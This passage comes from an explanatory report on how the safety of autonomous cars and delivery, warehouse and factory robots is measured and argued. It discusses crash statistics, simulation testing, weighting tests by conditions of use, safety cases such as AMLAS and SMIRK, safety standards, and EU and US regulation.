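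Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths, and it does not publish deaths separately. Its driverless cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. Human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 involvements on average, with a 33% chance of none, so the absence of fatal crashes is weak evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers.

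At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo had three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. If none was, the 95% upper limit on the expected number of fatal crashes would be three, half the human figure. If one was, the limit would be 4.7, still below six. If two or three were, it would be 6.3 or 7.8, and the data would be consistent with a rate as high as that of human drivers. This calculation is rough because the human rate comes from wider areas and earlier years. It suggests that an answer for deaths on city streets is close but depends on one or two crashes.

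Results for single cities are weaker still. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having no serious crashes over that distance.

### Crash rates and the detector

Fleet crash rates measure the whole system, including the detector, the planner, the maps, the remote staff and the choice of where to drive. A car that drives slowly past parked vehicles may avoid a child even if its detector finds the child late. A detector could therefore get worse without visibly changing the crash rate.

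Most of the crashes also provide little evidence about detection. In the IIHS sample, the Waymo car was stationary in 28 of the 64 crashes and was the striking vehicle in 11. Of the 183 injury crashes in Waymo's own data, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, where the reduction was only 48%. In many of these, someone probably drove into the back of a Waymo, which a better detector would seldom prevent. To measure the detector, a developer has to count the people it failed to report in time, including those the car never came close to hitting.

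### Scenario tests and simulation

Nearly every mile of ordinary driving is uneventful, so a scenario test recreates a difficult situation, such as a child running out from behind a parked car, and repeats it with different speeds, distances and lighting. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its own software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

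These crashes are a good test of whether the car avoids human mistakes, but not of whether it avoids mistakes that people rarely make, such as driving between cones into a closed lane.

Testers can also simulate ordinary traffic and count the crashes. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a test of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes that took 936 hours of computing. The simulated vehicle crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate used for comparison. The simulator gave the planner the correct position of every object and the state of every traffic light, so detection errors did not contribute to this crash rate.

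The crash rate was quick to measure because it was so high. At the human rate in that study, a crash would occur about once every 540,000 miles, so the simulator would have to run far longer to observe even a few.

A deliberate search for failures is faster. Software varies the scene step by step, for example by darkening a pedestrian's coat or lowering the sun, and keeps the changes that bring the car closer to a crash. This is an efficient way to find faults, but the share of tests that fail is not a failure rate. To recover one, each failure x needs the weight

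w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where p is how often such a scene occurs in use and q is how often the search generated it. If low sun occurs in 1% of real encounters and 50% of the tests, each failure in low sun counts as 1/50.

### Simulated and real sensor data

To test the perception system, the simulator must also produce camera images and lidar points that cause the same mistakes as real ones. Some results described earlier suggest that simulated and real data can differ greatly. Simulated sunlight did not lower a camera detector's score, and the simulated sensors in Feng and colleagues' tests had no noise.

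CORE, the system that infers safety rules from camera images, avoided the hazard in 93% of simulated runs and 87% of real ones, but there were too few runs to establish that its reliability differs between the two settings.

A detector can have the same average score on real and simulated images even when the simulator is unrealistic. Suppose it misses 5% of people in both, but the people it misses are mostly in dark coats in the real images and near the image edge in the simulated ones. Fixing the simulated misses may then fix none of the real ones. A better check is to recreate recorded scenes in the simulator and compare which people the detector misses in the real and simulated versions of each scene.

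### Weighting tests by conditions of use

An operational profile lists the conditions in which a robot works and how often each occurs. It lets a developer test rare conditions heavily and still estimate the overall failure rate:

failure rate = Σ (share of use) × (failure rate in that condition)

Suppose a warehouse robot's detector goes through 1,000 independent encounters in each of three kinds of light.

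| Condition | Share of use | Misses in 1,000 tests | Contribution to miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light | 90% | 1 | 0.09% |
| Dim light | 9% | 10 | 0.09% |
| Low sun through the loading door | 1% | 100 | 0.10% |

The estimated miss rate is 0.28%, whereas counting all 3,000 tests equally would give 3.7%. Recording 1,000 low-sun encounters during normal work would take about 100,000 encounters in total, so staging them saves much time. The table also shows that low sun causes over a third of the misses despite its small share of use.

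Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply this idea to much smaller regions of possible inputs. For each region, their model estimates how likely the robot is to receive an input from it and what share of slight variations within it the network misclassifies. Multiplying these two estimates and adding the results across all regions gives the probability that the network misclassifies a random input. A network that classifies a test image correctly but fails on many slight variations of it therefore receives a worse score.

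Dong and colleagues tried the model on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle, among other cases. The model assesses classification, so a developer would have to extend it to count people for whom the detector draws no box. Its estimate also depends on the profile. If low sun rises from 1% to 5% of encounters in winter, and normal light falls by the same amount, the miss rate in the example rises from 0.28% to 0.68% with no change in the detector.

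### When tests count for less than they seem

The rule of three requires independent trials. Treating ten frames of each person as ten trials makes the upper limit ten times too low. Separate encounters can also be related, because a warehouse robot meets the same staff in the same clothes every day. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of encounters per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 workers, 150 encounters each and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 encounters are worth about 190. If there are no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is then 1.6%, not 0.1%.

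Similar problems arise when the test data come from the same buildings as the training data. A network may have learned the shelves and lighting of those buildings, so its score will not measure how well it performs in new ones. Developers can prevent this by keeping whole sites out of training, but then each site counts as one trial. If a robot works well at all 20 test sites, it could still perform poorly at up to 14% of new sites.

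A change in operating domain raises the same question for cars. Waymo reports that its safety record stayed consistent as it expanded into more complex places such as airports, and that its results in Atlanta, which has its own road layouts and traffic patterns, are now statistically significant. This is encouraging for other warm American cities, but it is little help in judging safety in snow, because none of the cities in the data gets much of it.

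Software updates are harder to deal with, because miles driven with an old version are evidence about a different system. Suppose an old version drove 100 million miles without a certain failure and a new one has driven 5 million, also without it. Pooling the miles gives an upper limit on the failure rate 21 times lower than the new version's miles alone support. Waymo pools all its releases in the crash comparison. It argues that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse, and says it evaluates each release separately before use.

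Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, and its cars covered about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. At its average crash rates, a software release in use for one month would have about 11 injury crashes and 0.2 serious ones. A fault that doubled the injury crashes would probably show up in that month's data, but one that doubled the serious crashes would not.

After updating a detector, developers can test it on old recordings, because its output does not change what the sensors recorded. This does not work for a planner, because a car that brakes earlier would have recorded different images from then on. Old recordings also become weaker evidence if developers keep adjusting the detector until it passes tests on them.

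### Delivery and warehouse robots

The car comparisons rely on crash reports that NHTSA requires under an order that does not cover pavement robots. To make the same comparison for delivery or warehouse robots, researchers would need incident records and distances travelled from the operators. They would also need another benchmark, perhaps injuries per hour from manually driven carts, because delivery robots have no human drivers to compare with.

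The small-robot trials described earlier are far too short to replace such data. AgniNav's five collisions in 160 runs are consistent with a true rate between about 1% and 7% of runs. The robot that looked around corners with its arm camera completed all nine of its loops without a collision, which is consistent with a collision rate of up to 28% of loops.

Large operators could collect much better evidence quickly. At ten encounters with people per robot per hour, a fleet of 1,000 warehouse robots has 10,000 encounters every hour it runs. If the robots stored a few seconds of sensor data each time a safety scanner stopped them, staff could check whether the detector had reported the person. This would reveal only the misses in which the person came close to the robot, but those are the most important to count.

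## What must a developer show before the robot may operate?

Tests, monitors, safety scanners and proofs each cover part of the risk, so someone has to judge whether they are enough together. A safety case presents that judgement as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some laws require something close to a safety case before a vehicle may drive, while others leave it to the developer.

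### Claims, arguments and evidence

In a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) explain the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the robot does not run into people". Evidence is a fact that is relevant to the claim, such as a test result. The argument explains why the evidence justifies the claim.

Most top-level claims are too vague to test directly, so the developer breaks them into smaller ones. For the delivery robot in the corridor, these could be that the perception system reports anyone in the robot's path while they are still 3.6 m away, and that the robot stops within 1.5 seconds. Recorded encounters can support the first claim, and brake tests can support the second.

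The developer also has to justify inferring the large claim from the two small ones, using what Bloomfield and colleagues call a side claim. Here, the side claim would be that the two small claims cover every way the robot could hit someone. That is false, because a person can step out of a doorway 1 m ahead. The developer then has to add a claim about the robot's speed near doorways, or exclude corridors with such doorways from the operating domain.

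### One requirement, from hazard to deployment

Deciding what counts as evidence is harder for a neural network, because no engineer wrote the rules it follows. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a method developed at the University of York to address this problem. Each of its six stages produces documents for the safety case.

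*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), by researchers from Bosch and York, applies an earlier version of the process to a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. It starts with the hazard that the car fails to stop for someone crossing.

The first stage, scoping, turns this hazard into a requirement on one component. The car must stop if a pedestrian is crossing, so when the car is 50 m from the crossing, its detector must identify everyone on the crossing or within a metre of it. The operating domain is British roads in daylight and variable weather.

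Gauerhof and colleagues chose 50 m by assuming that a car at 60 km/h loses 20 km/h per second on a damp road. The stopping-distance formula gives 25 m for that braking, so the remaining 25 m allows a delay of 1.5 seconds before braking starts. However, this is fairly hard braking, and the requirement is supposed to allow a comfortable stop. At a gentler 3 m/s², braking takes 46 m, and a half-second delay brings the total to 55 m.

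In the second stage, the developer states the requirement in terms that apply to a network. The detector may miss a pedestrian in at most one of five frames and must place them within 50 cm of their true position. It must also keep working despite foreseeable faults, such as a scratched lens.

Choosing a performance measure is a safety decision. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, a car must detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 m, report a false one in fewer than 1% of frames, and locate signs to within 1.2 m. They replace these three limits with a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90, and the developer must show that a detector that reaches this score also meets the original limits.

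The third stage concerns data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Gauerhof and colleagues checked JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe, against their requirements. JAAD contained no British crossings, fog, running pedestrians or people with disabilities. Most pedestrians were also far closer to the car than 50 m, so the data barely covered the distance at which the car has to decide.

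In the fourth stage, developers train the network and test it themselves. The table shows the miss rates Gauerhof and colleagues measured, averaged over a range of false-alarm settings.

| Height of pedestrian in image | Fully visible | 25% to 75% hidden | More than 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 75 pixels | 46.8% | 54.1% | 62.2% |
| 75 to 100 pixels | 20.2% | 28.9% | 36.5% |
| 100 to 200 pixels | 8.0% | 16.1% | 25.7% |
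| 200 to 400 pixels | 7.5% | 13.2% | 19.1% |

At a focal length of 1,200 pixels, an adult 1.7 m tall appears only 41 pixels high at 50 m, smaller than anyone in the table. Even between 27 and 41 m, the network missed nearly half of the fully visible pedestrians. Gauerhof and colleagues could not check the one-in-five limit directly because they had no complete perception system to run the network in. They concluded that the public dataset was not good enough for this purpose, but the written requirements let them identify exactly which images were missing.

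Their study ends before the last two stages. In the fifth stage, verification, people who did not develop the network test it on data the developers never used, with extra examples of difficult conditions. In the sixth, deployment, engineers install the network on the vehicle's own computer and repeat the tests, because a small computer may store the network's weights with fewer digits, which can change its output. The developer also has to plan how to check the assumptions behind the case throughout the vehicle's life.

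### An emergency brake with a public safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) adapted the Bosch and York requirements and took them through all six stages. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Its code, images and safety case are public.

SMIRK works in four steps:

1. Radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds.
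2. A YOLOv5 detector checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian there.
3. An anomaly filter compresses and reconstructs that part of the image, and rejects it if the reconstruction is poor, which suggests that the object is unlike the training data.
4. If the detection also passes some simple plausibility rules, the car brakes fully.

The operating domain is simple: a rural road at up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. The table gives the results on the verification images.

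| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a miss, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% (text) or 3% (results) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

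SMIRK needs the filter because the detector alone produced too many false detections, but the filter also rejected real pedestrians and made misses within 50 m about 18 times as common. The last row is a problem for the safety case because the written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, while the results apply a limit of 3%. SMIRK meets only the 3% limit.

In Borg and colleagues' separate results for men, women and children, about 92% of the additional misses caused by the filter were images of the only adult man in the verification data, a construction worker. The training data had no construction workers, so the filter may have rejected him because of his clothing. Construction workers are among the people most likely to be standing in a road, and one wrong rejection could prevent braking for the whole encounter because SMIRK keeps treating a rejected object as an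 anomaly.

The 208,884 verification images contain just three simulated people, and the training images contain three others. Testing on these images can show that the detector handles different distances and walking directions, but three people are too few to show that it handles different people.

In system tests with pedestrians, SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 15 m from a car travelling at 11 m/s, and in the other, 20 m from a car travelling at 16 m/s. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², the car would need 16 m to stop in the first case and 29 m in the second, so even a perfect detector could not have prevented either collision. In a further 13 scenarios with cones, cubes and other shapes, SMIRK never braked.

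Both collisions count as passes, because the top-level requirement is only that SMIRK brakes when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A claim that the car does not hit people would have failed, and the developer would have had to limit the car's speed or where it drives.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. Every simulated pedestrian has the same radar signature, the filter is too unreliable to use within 10 m, and the simulated roads contain almost nothing that a detector could mistake for a person. They warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. Even this simple domain required 34 types of document. The industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, which may help explain why public safety cases are rare.

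### A person detector for a factory

Factories are much more restricted environments than roads, but it is still hard to meet factory safety limits with a learned detector. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues) describes work at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS on a fixed robot arm. Three ceiling cameras watch the area around the arm, which should stop when a person comes near but keep working when a driverless cart passes.

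The target was Performance Level b, or fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. On a deliberately difficult set of 2,520 frames, the detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people, or 25%. Kurzidem and colleagues calculate that combining nine consecutive frames would be enough:

0.2518⁹ ≈ 0.000004, which is below 0.00001

The paper states that this holds only if the frames are independent, but its examples of misses include someone bending down to tie a shoe and someone hidden behind a box they are carrying. Both can last for many frames.

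The calculation also compares the chance of missing a person in one group of nine frames with a limit that applies to a whole hour. At ten frames a second, an hour contains 4,000 such groups. If someone is in the area throughout, the expected number of complete misses is about 0.016 an hour, or 1,600 times the limit, even if the frames are independent.

As a fallback, the team added a conventional motion detector, which needs no training and does not depend on a person's posture or clothing. It can detect someone who is crouching and moving, but not someone lying still after a fall, whom the learned detector may also miss.

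Kurzidem and colleagues reject mean average precision (mAP) as a safety measure, which conflicts with the York stop-sign example. Their position is sounder, because a limit on how often the detector misses people relates more directly to the hazard and is easier to check while the robot is operating.

### Looking for reasons to say yes

A team that has spent years building a robot usually believes the robot is safe before anyone writes the safety case. The team may then collect evidence that supports this belief and overlook the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism in 2011 and argued that analysts should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe.

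The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had failed to identify the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for decades.

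Independent review is the usual remedy, but the Nimrod project also had an independent adviser, which Haddon-Cave criticised for approving work it had not checked properly. Engineers from a company that had not developed SMIRK's detector verified it and concluded, based on the 3% limit, that it met every requirement. Reviewers therefore need enough time and access to compare each result with the original requirement, and the freedom to withhold approval without losing the contract.

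Bloomfield and colleagues recommend recording doubts, which they call defeaters, in the case itself. Some defeaters are reasons to think a claim is false. For example, SMIRK is required to detect pedestrians whatever their appearance, and the rejected images of the construction worker count against the claim that it does. Other defeaters weaken the evidence for a claim without suggesting that it is false, such as the small number of people in the verification images. Each doubt stays in the case until someone answers it with further argument or evidence.

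Bloomfield and colleagues suggest finding doubts by writing a counter-case, which is an attempt to refute the claim. This directly addresses Leveson's criticism, provided that its writers have a reason to succeed, but it cannot reveal a hazard that nobody thinks of. There is also no agreed way to combine many doubts into one level of confidence, which Bloomfield and colleagues describe as a research topic.

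Performance indicators test the claims again once the robot is in use. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that a warehouse robot's detector misses at most one person in 1,000. If staff review 4,000 encounters and find 12 misses instead of the expected four or fewer, the claim is almost certainly false. The operator should then restrict the robots and revise the case. Paterson and colleagues cite a cancer-diagnosis tool whose use revealed hazards its designers had not identified.

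This is probably the strongest of the three remedies, because the evidence does not depend on what the developers believe. But people are already exposed to the robot by the time the evidence arrives, and the remedy works only if the operator commits in advance to a threshold for stopping the fleet.

### Voluntary standards

Standards answer different questions, so complying with one says little about the others.

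| Standard | Question | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | What happens if electronics or software malfunction? | Road vehicles |
| ISO 21448 | Could the vehicle be dangerous even with no fault? | Road vehicles |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | How should developers specify, train, test and monitor AI? | Road vehicles |
| UL 4600 | Does the safety case cover everything it should? | Autonomous products, mainly vehicles |
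| ISO 3691-4 | How must a driverless truck detect people, brake and stop? | Industrial trucks and carts |
| ISO 13482 | Is a robot safe to use close to people outside industry? | Personal care and service robots |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Which methods can support AI in a safety function? | Any |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | What must AI in a safety function satisfy? | Any (in development when the Fraunhofer team wrote) |

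The first two rows are easy to confuse. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a loose cable that cuts off the camera's image, while ISO 21448 covers failures in which nothing has broken, such as when low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera. Most failures of learned perception are of the second kind. In the Uber crash, for example, the tracking software ran as its engineers had written it.

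ISO 3691-4 is more concrete than the AI documents. For detecting people, it generally requires Performance Level d and specifies test objects, including an upright cylinder 7 cm across and 40 cm tall, roughly the size of a lower leg, and a cylinder lying on its side, 20 cm across and 60 cm long. A laser scanner can pass such a test repeatably, but a plain cylinder is a poor test for a network that recognises people by their appearance.

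Because machinery standards offer little guidance on AI, Kurzidem and colleagues borrowed the development process in ISO/PAS 8800, which is meant for cars. UL 4600 instead calls for a safety case with performance indicators and independent assessment. Neither document sets a maximum rate at which a network may miss people, so the developer has to choose a limit and justify it.

Like AMLAS, these standards are all voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. But a developer who ignores them may find it hard to convince a regulator, an insurer or a court.

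### European law

In the EU, warehouse and delivery robots count as machinery. The Machinery Directive of 2006 applies until the Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027. Both legally require the manufacturer to assess the risks, meet the essential safety requirements, keep technical documentation and attach a CE mark.

The new regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to work in a protected, enclosed zone, carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, or do both. An outside body must assess any safety function that relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Lawyers can dispute whether this requirement covers a network that stops learning before it is sold.

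A developer can often avoid that dispute by having a conventional safety scanner trigger the emergency stop and using the network only to choose routes. The law therefore gives manufacturers another reason to keep the two functions separate.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, matters less for robots than it appears to. Its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), dated 16 June, reports that Parliament approved the amendment, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council did so later that month.

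European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the rules' new start dates as 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The second date does not apply directly to warehouse robots, because the amendment also removed machinery from the high-risk rules that bind manufacturers directly. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act similarly leaves its requirements for cars to vehicle-approval law.

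Ståhl and Romani (2026), officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, object to this gap in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. Their example is a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise the driver's colleague and leaves no record of the cause. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this problem by requiring certain learned control systems to record data on safety decisions and keep it for a year. But those records are for national authorities, and the driver has no automatic right to see them.

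Ståhl and Romani also warn that technical standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. A product that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules, but few of these standards exist yet for high-risk AI. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that the first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The rest were still in development.

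The EU requires cars to be approved before sale. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h, with a driver who can take over on request. An EU regulation from 2022 covers vehicles that need no driver. Under both, the authority runs tests, examines the manufacturer's safety concept and audits how the manufacturer manages safety.

In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general, with a final vote scheduled for June. Approval would require a safety case and monitoring of the system in use. UN regulations of this type bind only the countries that apply them, and the United States is not a party to the underlying agreement.

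### US law

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no federal agency approves a driving system before it goes on the road. Most of those standards concern parts such as brakes, lights and seat belts. A car can meet all of them even if nobody outside the company has examined its object detector.

Federal regulators therefore act mainly after something has gone wrong. A company that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and provide a free remedy. NHTSA can investigate, and it can order a recall if the company refuses to carry one out. Companies must also comply with NHTSA's crash-reporting order or face fines.

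States decide who may operate on their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs permission from the state's utilities commission. The department can restrict a permit at short notice, as when it barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026. This power resembles a performance indicator with legal force, although California had not published in advance how many wrong lane entries would trigger a restriction.

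### Rules for pavement robots

Many US states regulate delivery robots by weight and speed. Virginia's first law, in 2017, allowed up to 50 pounds (23 kg) and 10 mph. Pennsylvania's, in 2020, allowed up to 550 pounds (250 kg) without cargo and 12 mph on pavements. A robot at Pennsylvania's limits has about 16 times as much kinetic energy as one at Virginia's. Such laws typically also require the robot to give way to pedestrians and the operator to have insurance. Japan has allowed remotely supervised delivery robots since April 2023, at up to 6 km/h, if the operator notifies the authorities.

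Limits on weight and speed are easy to enforce and reduce the harm from a direct impact, but they typically do not require the operator to show how often the robot misses people. With the brakes and half-second delay of the delivery robot in the earlier examples, a robot travelling at 12 mph would need about 12 m to stop. An operator could therefore comply with the speed limit while using a detector that detects children only within 8 m.
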